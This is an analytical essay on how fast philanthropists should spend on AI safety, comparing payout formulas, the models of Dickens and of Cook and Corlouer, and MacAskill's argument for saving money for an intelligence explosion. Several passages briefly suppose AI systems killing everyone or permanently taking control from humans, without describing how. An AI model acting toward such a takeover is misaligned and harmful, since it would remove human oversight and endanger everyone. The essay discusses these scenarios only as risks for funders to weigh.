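*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) distinguishes longtermism from what MacAskill called the hinge of history hypothesis, the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever. His impression was that many longtermists put the chance that this is true of the present century above 30%. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2022) gives two arguments against the hypothesis. The first is that if an enormous number of people will ever live, then before we look at the evidence, it is very unlikely that we are among the most influential of them, and he finds the evidence too weak to overcome that. The second is that people's ability to influence events has grown over time, so we should expect later people to have more of it than we do.

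The argument from numbers depends on treating our place in history as a random draw, but we already know some unusual things about it. If humanity has a long future, we are very early in it, and only early generations can prevent the later ones from existing. It is hard to say how much weight this objection deserves, and MacAskill's argument from growing influence doesn't depend on the random draw.

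A funder can choose a payout rate without settling whether the present is the most important time in history. At a 5% return, a dollar kept for ten years becomes $1.63, so spending it now is better if a dollar of spending in ten years will do less than about 61% as much good as one today. Over twenty years, the break-even point is 38%. In either case, spending now is better if opportunities get worse by more than about 5% a year over the period. Conversely, someone who is sure that this century is the most important ever might still think that the best year to spend is 2040.

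Holden Karnofsky applied the question to a single foundation in posts for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2015 and 2016. He was advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and compared possible grants with the "last dollar" it would otherwise spend. On this view, a foundation should turn down a grant today only if it expects even the worst grant it will ever make to be better, so it has to identify the later grants it is saving for.

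One reason to expect good grants later is that donors will know more. Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that this was the best reason to wait. Trammell similarly told Wiblin and colleagues that a donor two hundred years ago couldn't have known to pay for bed nets against malaria. But somebody has to pay for the research and failed projects that produce this knowledge, and nobody will if every donor waits for better information. Defenders of a patient fund can reply that it needs to spend only a little to learn, or that it can learn from what impatient donors do. The second reply works for one fund among many but not for a whole field, because if every fund waited, there would be no impatient donors to learn from.

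Spending now can also compound. A grant that trains five researchers may lead to ten more when those five begin to supervise students. MacAskill allows for this by counting efforts to increase the number of altruists as a form of investment. But such growth slows once a field has recruited most of the people who might join. Suppose that the effect of a field-building grant grows by 20% a year for ten years and then by 3%, about as fast as the world economy. After ten years the grant is worth nearly four times as much as the same money invested in stocks at 5%. The stocks catch up about seventy years later. Under these assumptions, field-building is the better choice for a funder who cares mostly about the next decade, but stocks are better for one planning for centuries.

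Some opportunities also disappear, as when a law passes without an amendment that a small group could have drafted, or a good researcher takes another job. When Trammell talked to Wiblin and colleagues, he was suspicious of how often people reasoned this way. Donors concerned with global poverty, farm animals and existential risk each had their own reasons for thinking their cause needed the money right away. He noted that the estimated cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended malaria charities had fallen from about $3,400 to about $2,000, although many people had expected the cheap opportunities to run out. His suspicion is a fair general warning, but it can't show that any particular deadline is imaginary.

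### Whether the fund survives

Dickens uses an estimate that a nation has a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year, and he suggests that an institution built to last might do about as well. At that rate, a fund has a 61% chance of lasting a century. A dollar invested at 5% would grow to about $131 in that time, so its expected value is $80. Even at a 2% yearly risk, the fund has a 13% chance of surviving and the expected value is about $17. The risk of losing the fund therefore doesn't by itself defeat the case for giving later, as long as the yearly return is well above the yearly risk.

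Value drift is harder to measure. A commenter on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* objected that many institutions survived for centuries only by changing their values completely, as the Catholic Church has since the eleventh century. A fund that lasts 300 years and then pays for something its founder would have hated has failed its founder, but it still counts as a success in survival statistics. Strict rules can prevent drift, but they also lock in the founder's mistakes.

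The historical record of expropriation is discouraging. Islamic endowments called waqfs were meant to last forever, and most of the old ones are gone. Defenders of patient philanthropy answer that these losses weren't independent. If a conqueror who seizes every fund in a region arrives on average once in two hundred years, the funds are all lost at once, and each has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. A region with no surviving funds is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of only 0.5%. This is a good statistical point, but a new fund facing that risk would still have a 99.3% chance of failing within the millennium. The risk may also rise as the fund grows, because a government has more reason to seize a trillion dollars than a million, and this calculation leaves that out.

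The law often prevents funds from accumulating income for long periods. In the mid-twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts that were to collect compound interest for 500 years or more. Trammell cites a 1961 newspaper report of fears that such trusts would "shatter the nation's financial structure". In the 1970s, Pennsylvania's courts found the accumulation unreasonable and required the trusts to pay out their income every year. In England and Wales, a charitable trust created since 2010 can usually accumulate income for only 21 years. An American private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its assets each year, so it can't grow if it earns only 5%. Donor-advised funds and public charities have more room to accumulate, though legislators could change the rules.

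### Franklin's bequests and the Patient Philanthropy Fund

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the rest. He expected each fund to reach £4,061,000 after another century, about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day, which the city and its state would divide.

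By 1990 Boston's fund held roughly $5 million and Philadelphia's roughly $2 million. Both had survived the Civil War, several financial panics and the end of the apprenticeship system that supplied the borrowers. Boston had used its first payout to build a technical school. But prices had risen about fifteenfold, so Boston's fund could buy only about 75 times as much as the original gift. If Boston had never taken out its halfway payment, the multiple might have been around 300, a return of a little under 3% a year. At the 7% that Trammell quoted for shares, money multiplies by about 750,000 in two hundred years. The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's managers, who mostly made loans rather than buying shares, but it shows how much the argument for giving later depends on trustees investing well for generations. Both funds also had a famous founder, and we hear less about funds that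 vanished.

The main modern attempt, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, is much smaller. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, opened it in 2021 with $1 million from its first supporters. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund would become independent once it reached $100 million, or after ten years if it had at least $10 million by then. At $10 million it could start buying stakes in private companies. Until then the money is mostly in a low-cost global index fund.

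Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists $3,249,320 invested, without a date. If the fund holds about that much at the end of 2026, it would need to grow by 25% a year, including new gifts, to reach $10 million by late 2031. The fund's policy is to grant less than 1% of its assets a year until an extraordinary opportunity appears. It granted $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025, for a total of $9,993. These small grants are meant to keep the managers in practice, but giving away $2,000 probably teaches them little about grantmaking.

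The 2025 grant went to METR, for its evaluations of AI capabilities and its research on how long a task AI systems can complete. The fund is therefore paying a small amount for evidence about when it should stop waiting. In 2020, Trammell, who sits on its management committee, was asked whether patient donors should spend on COVID-19. He thought probably not, since most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were willing to pay for such things. His rough criterion was that patient donors should wait for crises whose effects last unusually long. Transformative AI would clearly qualify, but a fund that recognizes the moment only when everyone else does may have little time left to spend $3 million well, let alone $100 million.

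### How much later there is

All of these calculations assume a long future for spending the money. The funder with a 1% discount rate and η = 1 spends about 10% of its budget, measured in today's money, in the first ten years and takes 69 years to spend half. The value of the other half of the budget therefore depends on what charitable money can do after about 2095.

Giving later depends on a long period in which the patient funder's returns can pay off, and short timelines could eliminate that period. If transformative AI arrives in the 2030s and kills everyone, any unspent money will be useless. If it arrives and goes well, the world may be so rich, or so different, that the money can do little good. One way to include this in the formula is to add the yearly chance of AI's arrival to ρ, which can easily raise it from 1% to 10% or more.

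In his own treatment of extinction, Trammell supposes that a dollar spent in a given year lowers that year's chance of catastrophe by some amount. Saving the dollar for a later year is better only if that amount falls more slowly than the investment grows. If most of the danger lies in the next ten years, the amount drops sharply afterward. Even someone with a discount rate of zero, who cares about people a million years from now as much as about people today, could then want to spend the whole fund within the decade.

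## Models of how fast to spend when transformative AI may be near

A hazard rate is the yearly chance that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If transformative AI has a constant hazard rate λ (lambda), the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−λt). Suppose that money does no good once it has arrived. A dollar spent in year t then counts only if AI is still to come, so the funder multiplies its value by e^(−λt) as well as by the ordinary discount e^(−ρt). Together these make e^(−(ρ + λ)t), and ρ + λ takes the place of ρ in the formula for a patient funder's payout:

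x₀/K = (ρ + λ + (η − 1)r)/η

When η = 1, the share of capital to spend each year is ρ + λ, the discount rate plus the hazard rate. A funder with a discount rate of 1% who thinks the hazard rate is 15% should pay out 16% of its capital a year instead of 1%. The discount rate has to exclude the danger from AI, because the hazard rate already includes it.

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the median wait is ln 2/λ, or about 4.6 years when λ is 15%. The table shows the payout for each median wait, given a discount rate of 1% and a return of 5%.

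| Median wait for transformative AI | Hazard rate | Payout if η = 0.7 | If η = 1 | If η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 34.7% | 48.8% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| 4 years | 17.3% | 24.0% | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| 12 years | 5.8% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| 24 years | 2.9% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

These numbers are only an illustration. They are based on the assumptions that a single funder can find uses for any amount of money in any year, that its investments earn a steady return, that leftover money is worthless, and that each year's work is a separate contribution that never becomes outdated. The last assumption is defensible for research, since a result from year t is useful if AI arrives any time after t, but much safety work does become outdated.

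Even at 16%, the funder's capital shrinks by only about 11% a year, so $100 million becomes $60 million by the median date and $33 million after ten years. The funder accepts having more than half its money left at the median date because each extra dollar spent in a given year does less good than the last, and because AI may come late.

The constant hazard rate is the least realistic assumption. The Metaculus forecast for general AI, which has a median of November 2030, implies a hazard rate of about 21% a year until March 2028, 15% from then until the median date, and 12% from then until October 2036. If general AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, forecasters expect to wait a good while longer. When η = 1, the best payout is one divided by the average wait (with distant years discounted), and a long tail of late dates raises the average much more than the median. A log-normal curve, which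 has such a tail, gives a payout of about 12% when fitted to the Metaculus median and upper quartile, compared with 18% for a constant hazard rate with nearly the same median.

### A model that values the leftover money

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021) uses a mathematical model to test the intuition that short timelines call for fast spending. The model treats all AI safety donors as one actor with a fixed amount of starting capital. The date AGI arrives and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both unknown, and each follows a log-normal distribution. Once a decade, the donors choose how much to spend on research, and they invest the rest. Humanity survives if they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. If humanity survives, the donors get a benefit equal to the logarithm of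 their remaining money.

If the median arrival date for AGI is around 2050, as surveys of researchers suggested at the time, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the donors spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't appeared. Shorter timelines therefore favor faster spending, but even the highest rate doesn't exceed an ordinary foundation's payout.

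Dickens called this a toy model. Its donors choose only once per decade, which kept the problem small enough for his software to solve. As a result, the model can't distinguish a plan that spends the money in 2027 from one that spends it in 2035, a limitation that matters a lot for people with short timelines.

The logarithm matters even more. In Dickens's first version of the model, leftover money had no value and the donors only tried to prevent extinction. They spent a much larger share of their budget each decade. When timelines were short and investment returns fairly low, they spent a little at first and then everything left at once, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. He worried that this made the question trivial, because people who can buy only one thing will of course spend heavily on it. So he added a use for money after AGI to see whether shorter timelines would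 still mean faster spending.

A reader objected that an altruist shouldn't value leftover money this way. If friendly AGI secures an enormous future, the donors' remaining capital adds almost nothing to it, yet the model treats having more money left as worth a slightly higher chance of extinction. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI and had chosen the version that gave the stronger qualitative result. His reply reasonably defends the claim that timelines matter but gives little support for the 5% figure.

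Another problem is that the 5% ceiling, taken literally, partly depends on the unit in which donors count their money. Extinction counts as zero and survival counts as the logarithm of the remaining money, so changing the unit changes the value of survival. Donors with $1 billion left would give up half of it to raise their chance of survival by about 3.5% of its current level if they counted in dollars, but they would want a rise of about 11% if they counted in millions of dollars.

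### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model and arrives at much higher annual spending rates, 5% to 35%. It also assumes that one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. The funder can buy research, which covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models, or influence, which is its degree of control over how AI developers behave. Influence can come from personal relationships or from legislation.

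The model keeps track of three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. Let x_R and x_I be the yearly spending on research and influence. With the authors' best guesses filled in, the stocks change each year as follows:

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

Money grows at the rate r and falls with spending. The exponent 0.3 in the second line, which corresponds to η = 0.7 in the hazard-rate formula, means that doubling the year's research spending produces only 23% more new research. The stock of research loses 3% of its value a year as the technology changes. Influence has steeper diminishing returns. It also fades at 25% a year, enough to halve it in under three years, because the companies where the funder has friends lose ground to others. The factor I^0.3 reflects that having influence makes it easier to get more. The factor c(t) represents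 competition. The authors guess that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into a single number called preparedness, S, and each can partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. At the bottom of the curve, extra preparedness hardly helps. In the middle it helps a great deal, and near the top success is already likely. The funder wants to maximize

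U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and d is a discount rate of 2% for other catastrophes. U is therefore roughly the overall chance of success. Money appears nowhere in it, so leftover money is worthless.

Finding the best spending schedule for the century is a problem in optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The method gives each stock a shadow price at every date, which is how much one more unit of that stock would raise U. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar left in the account are all worth the same, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar. The schedule must also start from the funder's known stocks and end the period with no money left. A computer searches for a schedule that meets all these conditions,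 but Cook and Corlouer warned that the search can settle on a good schedule that isn't the best one.

### The grid of timelines and difficulty

They solved the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case, and 4% in the hard case, which also had a flatter curve. Each cell below gives the average share of capital to spend per year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year, which was somewhat more than donors were spending at the time.

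| Difficulty | Median AGI arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

The paper's figures don't quite agree. The gain over the community's rate is 15% to 50% in the summary and 18% to 40% in the introduction, but goes as low as 1.55% in the table of results, which is used here. The paper also gives both 6.5% and about 5% for the hard case with a 2050 median. These gains are relative, so if the plan of spending 4% had a 30% chance of success, a gain of 15% would raise it to 34.5%.

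The hard row changes most with the AGI date because of the S-shaped curve. A funder near the flat bottom gets little from a small effort. If AGI is due in 2030, the funder's only chance of reaching the steep part in time is to spend heavily. It does better to let its capital grow and reach the steep part later if AGI is due in 2050.

According to the summary, the best schedule was also 5% to 15% better in most cases than spending only the returns. The model's money grew by 20% a year at first, slowing toward 8.5%, because the growth rate was based on the past growth of donors' total wealth, including the arrival of new donors. A funder that spent only its returns was therefore paying out 20% a year at the start. An ordinary endowment that pays out 5% is much closer to the 4% plan, which did considerably worse when timelines were short, so the 5% to 15% gap doesn't show that a perpetual endowment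 is nearly as good as the best schedule.

The growth rate also makes it risky for a single foundation to copy the numbers in the grid. Paying out 25% a year from a pool that grows by 20% a year shrinks it by about 5% a year. If a foundation had a 5% return and no new donors, its assets would shrink by about 20% a year at the same payout.

### What moves the answer

Cook and Corlouer changed one input at a time to see how the spending schedule would respond. The funder spent faster when the discount rate was higher, as in the hazard-rate formula, or when returns diminished less sharply. If capital grew more slowly, the funder spent less, but still more than the community was spending and more than its capital was growing.

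The funder's spending rate also depended on its starting capital. With ten times as much, it spent a much larger share each year because it could move directly to the steep part of the curve, while with a tenth as much, it saved first. Ten times the capital roughly doubled U, and a tenth cut it by about 70%. In the hazard-rate formula, by contrast, the best payout rate does not depend on the fund's size.

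If research and influence were very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend fast to build up influence, which it had less of. If they were perfect substitutes, the funder spent almost entirely on research. Spending should be faster if research gets cheaper as it accumulates, because the work can then be split among more people, but it should also be faster if research gets more expensive. The authors expected the first result but were puzzled by the second, which they left for later work.

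These results rest on guesses about the model's adjustable inputs, of which there are around 40. Cook, who estimated them, said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". In November 2022 he added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and looked for simple plans that did well on average. Among plans that spend a fixed share every year, the best spent 4% to 6%. When he allowed the rate to change once, in 2030, the best plan spent about 8% a year until then and 6% afterward.

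The 35% figure comes from only one corner of the grid. The simulation used few samples, and it let the funder keep money for a last-minute effort, which favors saving. Still, it represents a real funder's position better than any single cell does, because a real funder doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard. Its result is also not far from Dickens's 5%.

### Why the two models disagree

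When the median estimate for transformative AI is about a decade away, donors in Dickens's model spend 5% a year, while the funder in Cook and Corlouer's spends 25% to 35%. Much of the gap arises because money left over when transformative AI arrives has value in Dickens's model but not in Cook and Corlouer's. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, leftover money also had no value, and donors spent far more. Cook has since sided with that version, guessing in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that capital most likely won't be useful after AGI. Cook also thought more aggressive donating made sense.

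The models also differ on whether a funder can make up for lost time. In Dickens's model, donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting unless AGI arrives in the meantime, and they earn investment returns. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the exponent of 0.3 means that spending more in a single year brings diminishing returns. Spending $100 million a year on research for ten years produces about five times as much as spending $1 billion in one year, because 10 × 100^0.3 is about 40 and 1,000^0.3 is about 8. Later spending can't fully make up for a year without any, so the funder wants to start early even if AGI is some way off. The second assumption seems closer to the truth because real research groups need time to hire and learn, although how quickly the field could absorb money is a separate question.

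Influence adds to the difference. Dickens's donors buy only research, while Cook and Corlouer's funder also buys influence, which was getting more expensive every year. The rising price is a reason to buy early, but influence also fades quickly, so a funder who buys it ten years before AGI arrives will have little left by then.

Neither model handles other people's work well. Cook and Corlouer thought this was probably their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If universities and companies will do most of the safety research anyway, the funder's pace hardly matters. They also left out the possibility of using influence to delay AGI, for instance by getting a law passed. They expected this omission to matter little if AGI was close.

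### The fire alarm and the units of money

Cook and Corlouer's model can include a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows the date and can spend part of its remaining money. The results in the grid exclude it. Letting the funder spend 10% of its money over six months during the alarm raised U by 36%, and 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The best schedule also spent faster before the alarm, even though the funder now had a useful last chance to save for.

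Trammell, whose own models favor patience, commented that the work was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, he said that the value of spending after the alarm relative to spending before it depended on the units used to measure money.

The problem comes from the exponent on spending, which was lowered from 0.3 to 0.05 after the alarm because money was expected to buy less research then. Suppose the funder spends $100 million in a year. Measured in millions, that is 100, and it buys 100^0.3, or about 4 units of research, before the alarm and 100^0.05, or about 1.3 units, after it. Measured in billions, the same sum is 0.1, and it buys about 0.5 units before the alarm and 0.9 after. Changing the units therefore makes the same spending appear more productive after the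 alarm instead of much less. Multiplying each term by a constant would fix this, as long as anyone who changed the units also adjusted the constants.

This problem doesn't affect the grid, which includes no spending after an alarm. Cook's random simulation is less affected because it used the same exponent before and after the alarm. The problem does affect the gains of 36% and 56%. Cook later called the implementation "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't recomputed the results. Those two figures are therefore not a sound basis for deciding how much money to hold back for an emergency, though the idea that a last-minute reserve could be valuable doesn't depend on them.

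Trammell also pointed out that a funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes the problem a game. In his own game, a patient funder holds back because impatient ones are already paying for the early years. A foundation with 2% of the field's money therefore can't simply apply the grid to itself. If the other 98% is being spent too slowly, the foundation should probably spend much faster than the grid suggests, and if the others are already spending at 40% a year, it may do more good by waiting.

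### What better forecasts are worth

If the right spending rate depends on timelines, a funder might want to pay for better forecasts before setting it. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate the value of better forecasts. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one from Metaculus (median 2039).

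If a funder goes from being nearly certain of the medium timeline to being nearly certain of the short one, and changes its spending to match, U rises by about 40%. The opposite change raises it by about 20%. These figures come from his summary, while his worked example for a problem of medium difficulty gives 35% and 20%. If the problem is hard, funders who are very confident in short timelines and wrong gain the most from changing their view, because they would otherwise spend money they would need later. If the problem is easy, there is less to gain, probably because AGI goes fairly well whatever the funder does.

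Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline hardly alters the best spending schedule, and adjusting for a change of less than 10 percentage points brings little or no gain from any starting point. This is because spending slightly faster or slower than the best pace makes little difference. A funder who already takes both timelines seriously therefore has little reason to delay grants to wait for a slightly better forecast. Cook also noted that donors in 2022 were spending less than even the medium timeline justified, so faster spending was right on either view. He was less confident in these results than in the original ones.

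### The 2022 inputs and the present

The $4 billion of starting capital is out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, had $32.3 billion, and that roughly 15% of it was for AI risk. More than half of the total was the $17 billion that Forbes attributed to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Without him, the same method gives about $2.3 billion. In the model, donors with less starting capital should save more at first, so the grid's spending rates were probably too high for the money that existed at the end of 2022.

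Timelines have moved the other way. The Metaculus median for AGI was eighteen years off in October 2022, at 2040, and only four years off by late October 2026. The shortest timeline in the grid, the 2030 column, had a median eight years ahead. Every row of the grid rises as the date gets closer, so for someone who accepts the Metaculus forecast, the best rate would now be above the one in the 2030 column if nothing else had changed. In the hazard-rate formula with η = 0.7, cutting the median wait from eight years to four doubles the best payout, from about 12% to 24%.

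The other inputs have mixed effects. If donors have more money than in 2022, or if their wealth is growing faster, the model favors faster spending. More competition for the attention of AI companies and governments makes influence more expensive, which is a stronger reason to have bought it earlier than to buy it now. If AI systems can do useful safety research, later research would cost less, which is a reason to hold some money back. Larger safety budgets at companies and in governments would make the funder's own pace matter less. The old grid doesn't directly give today's rate, but the change in timelines is large, and only large changes favoring slower spending would cancel it.

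### Whether short timelines deserve priority

The models weight each arrival date by its probability, but a funder also has to ask in which of those futures its money can do the most. Many people in AI safety think the answer is the early ones. If AI comes soon, few others will have had time to prepare, so each dollar or researcher counts for more. The risk that AI systems take control from humans is probably higher as well, which leaves more risk to reduce. Work meant for short timelines often stays useful if AI comes late, since a team that forms to deal with an emergency in 2027 can still do research in 2035. And only people acting now can help if AI comes soon, while the later cases will still be open next year. (The money spent won't be, of course.)

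Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, answers this argument. They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. They compare timelines in which AI research and development is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

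They accept that short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous. But a later date gives donors longer to build up resources, and the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over the nine years to the end of 2035, that would multiply its resources by between 2.4 and 7.5. People would also understand the problem better, and could start large projects that are impossible to finish by 2027. (The growth has a cost for the argument, because when a field has seven times the resources, an extra dollar usually adds less.)

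Taylor and MacAskill's more unusual point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is likely to go well in other respects. They each estimated the chances that this world avoids extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, that its decision-makers have good enough values, and that those people don't go wrong as they reflect and bargain. Multiplying these chances together gives the value of a future without AI takeover, as a share of the best possible future.

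| Automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both give their highest estimate to 2035, the middle date. They think power is more likely to end up in a few hands in 2027 because progress would be so sudden. They think China is much more likely to lead by 2045, and they expect a worse outcome if an authoritarian government leads. On these numbers, a project aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) than one aimed at 2035 to do the same good.

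Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates differ by a factor of about four in overall level, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first. If a dollar reduces the risk equally in both timelines, someone who thinks the 2027 date is twice as likely as the 2035 one should still prefer the earlier date under either set of estimates.

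For funders, though, the conclusion rests on Forethought's expectation that people, not money, will be scarce on short timelines, since it is hard to find uses for tens of billions of dollars when nobody has time to train new staff. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start today should therefore concentrate on short timelines, and funders on dates closer to 2035. People working on how good the future will be, apart from the risk of takeover, should look further ahead, perhaps to 2045.

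A funder can aim at 2035 without saving its money until then. A grant that trains researchers in 2027 may do most of its good eight years later, and Taylor and MacAskill say that people often need to start work for longer timelines now. Their argument bears more on which projects a funder should choose than on its payout rate. It supports holding money back mainly if slower progress leaves a period in which funders can pay for large numbers of AI systems, still under human control, to do safety research. A funder could then run as many copies of a capable AI researcher as its budget allowed, without the years it takes to train human researchers.

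## Whether money keeps its use after transformative AI arrives

The hazard-rate formula produces high recommended payouts because it assumes that money does no good after transformative AI arrives. People who expect it to arrive soon disagree among themselves about that assumption. The usefulness of unspent money depends on whether transformative AI arrives and, if it does, how the arrival goes.

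If AI systems kill everyone or permanently take control, any money a foundation has left will have achieved nothing, and the foundation should have spent it earlier on prevention. Much the same is true if a small group uses AI to seize power, because the foundation would keep only what that group let it keep. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* lists this kind of power seizure among its research topics.

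If transformative AI arrives and goes well, money may still exist, but donating it may do little additional good. Disease and poverty could be nearly gone, or governments and new billionaires could pay to fix whatever problems remain.

There could also be a transition, possibly a short one, in which AI systems can do most human work but people haven't settled what happens next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research drive very rapid AI progress, leading to a century of technological progress in a few years. People would have to make many decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, space resources and the treatment of digital minds, and these would be hard to reverse. A funder could still influence them by paying for research or campaigning for a law.

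The last possibility is a false alarm. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a November 2031 in which AI is far more capable, governments are still in charge, and there has been no catastrophic loss of control. The writer expects people who now think catastrophe could be two or three years away to start saying five or ten years, and then fifteen. A fund that had spent everything by 2030 would have nothing left for those years, and donors might be harder to persuade a second time.

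Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, suggests a rule for households that also works for this case. Under the rule, people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement, and save that percentage of their usual savings. The Metaculus forecast gives a one-in-four chance that general AI arrives after October 2036, so someone retiring then would save a quarter of the usual amount. The hazard-rate formula scales down later spending in much the same way when η = 1.

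### MacAskill's case for waiting

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation recorded in July 2026 with his colleague Tom Davidson, MacAskill argues that AGI isn't a hard deadline and that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. Forethought presented this as early-stage research. Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, includes no paper on the argument, but its latest entry, from June 2026, predates the conversation.

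MacAskill thinks that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect invested money to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in transformative AI. OscarD, a grantmaker at the AI safety funder Macroscopic who leans toward MacAskill's view, considers returns of 50% to 100% a year a reasonable expectation for funds that bet on AI, though such returns are far from assured.

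Today, a donor with that much money would run into a shortage of people, because a charity whose budget grows tenfold usually can't find ten times as many good staff within a year. That limit disappears if AI systems become genuine substitutes for human workers. MacAskill suggests that a donor could even let an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, run a foundation.

AI labor would also make research cheaper, but it may not lower the cost of land, materials or legal permission. MacAskill and Davidson expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions. Suppose the cost of a research program falls from $50 million to $500,000 in a few months. A donor who is ready could fund a hundred programs for the earlier price of one before a government that sets its budget once a year responds. But a fund that has made almost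 no grants for years may well be too slow to do the same.

They propose spending the money on AI researchers to speed up work that makes the world safer or wiser, such as biodefense, information security, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). They also mention neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and social choice theory (the study of how groups combine their members' preferences). They think a richer world could still need charity if only a small elite had access to superintelligent medical, financial, and strategic advice.

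MacAskill wants donors to keep giving before the crucial time. He estimates that the good opportunities available now could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best use of money is often spending that will let a donor give more, and more effectively, when that time comes.

He worries that the whole argument might fail if learning to give on a large scale takes calendar time. If a funder waits a year to see what each grant achieved before making a better one, four rounds take four years. A million AI researchers could plan all four rounds in an afternoon, but they couldn't observe the first round's results in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a reason to start early, arguing that people can't always delegate the challenges of this period to future AI systems.

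MacAskill and Davidson discuss having donors irrevocably give their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution, to guard against value drift over a long period of saving. In the US, this could conflict with the rest of the plan because rules on payouts and shareholdings limit a private foundation's freedom to stay invested.

MacAskill considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, which makes sense. Someone who gives $10,000 a year doesn't run into hiring limits, because a good group can nearly always use another $10,000. Small donors also find it hard to get the returns, since the AI hedge funds OscarD has in mind mostly admit only the very wealthy. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) points out that many small donors can do things in American elections that one rich donor can't, because the law limits each donor to $7,000 per campaign.

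### Five percent or half

Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, replied to MacAskill in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, an unpublished draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30% to 50% was closer to right.

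For a donor with $10 billion, that is $500 million compared with $3 billion to $5 billion. Spread over the three years and five months that remained, and ignoring growth, the first amount is about 1.5% of the $10 billion a year and the second is 9% to 15%.

An established American private foundation couldn't legally follow MacAskill's 5% advice unless it had already paid out well above the minimum in earlier years. The four yearly minimums due from the end of 2026 through the end of 2029 add up to nearly 20% of its assets if their value holds steady. Even a new foundation that fully uses the set-aside rules has to pay out almost 10% in its first four years. The advice is therefore mainly an option for people who still hold their wealth personally, in a donor-advised fund, or in a limited liability company.

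### Crowding by later donors

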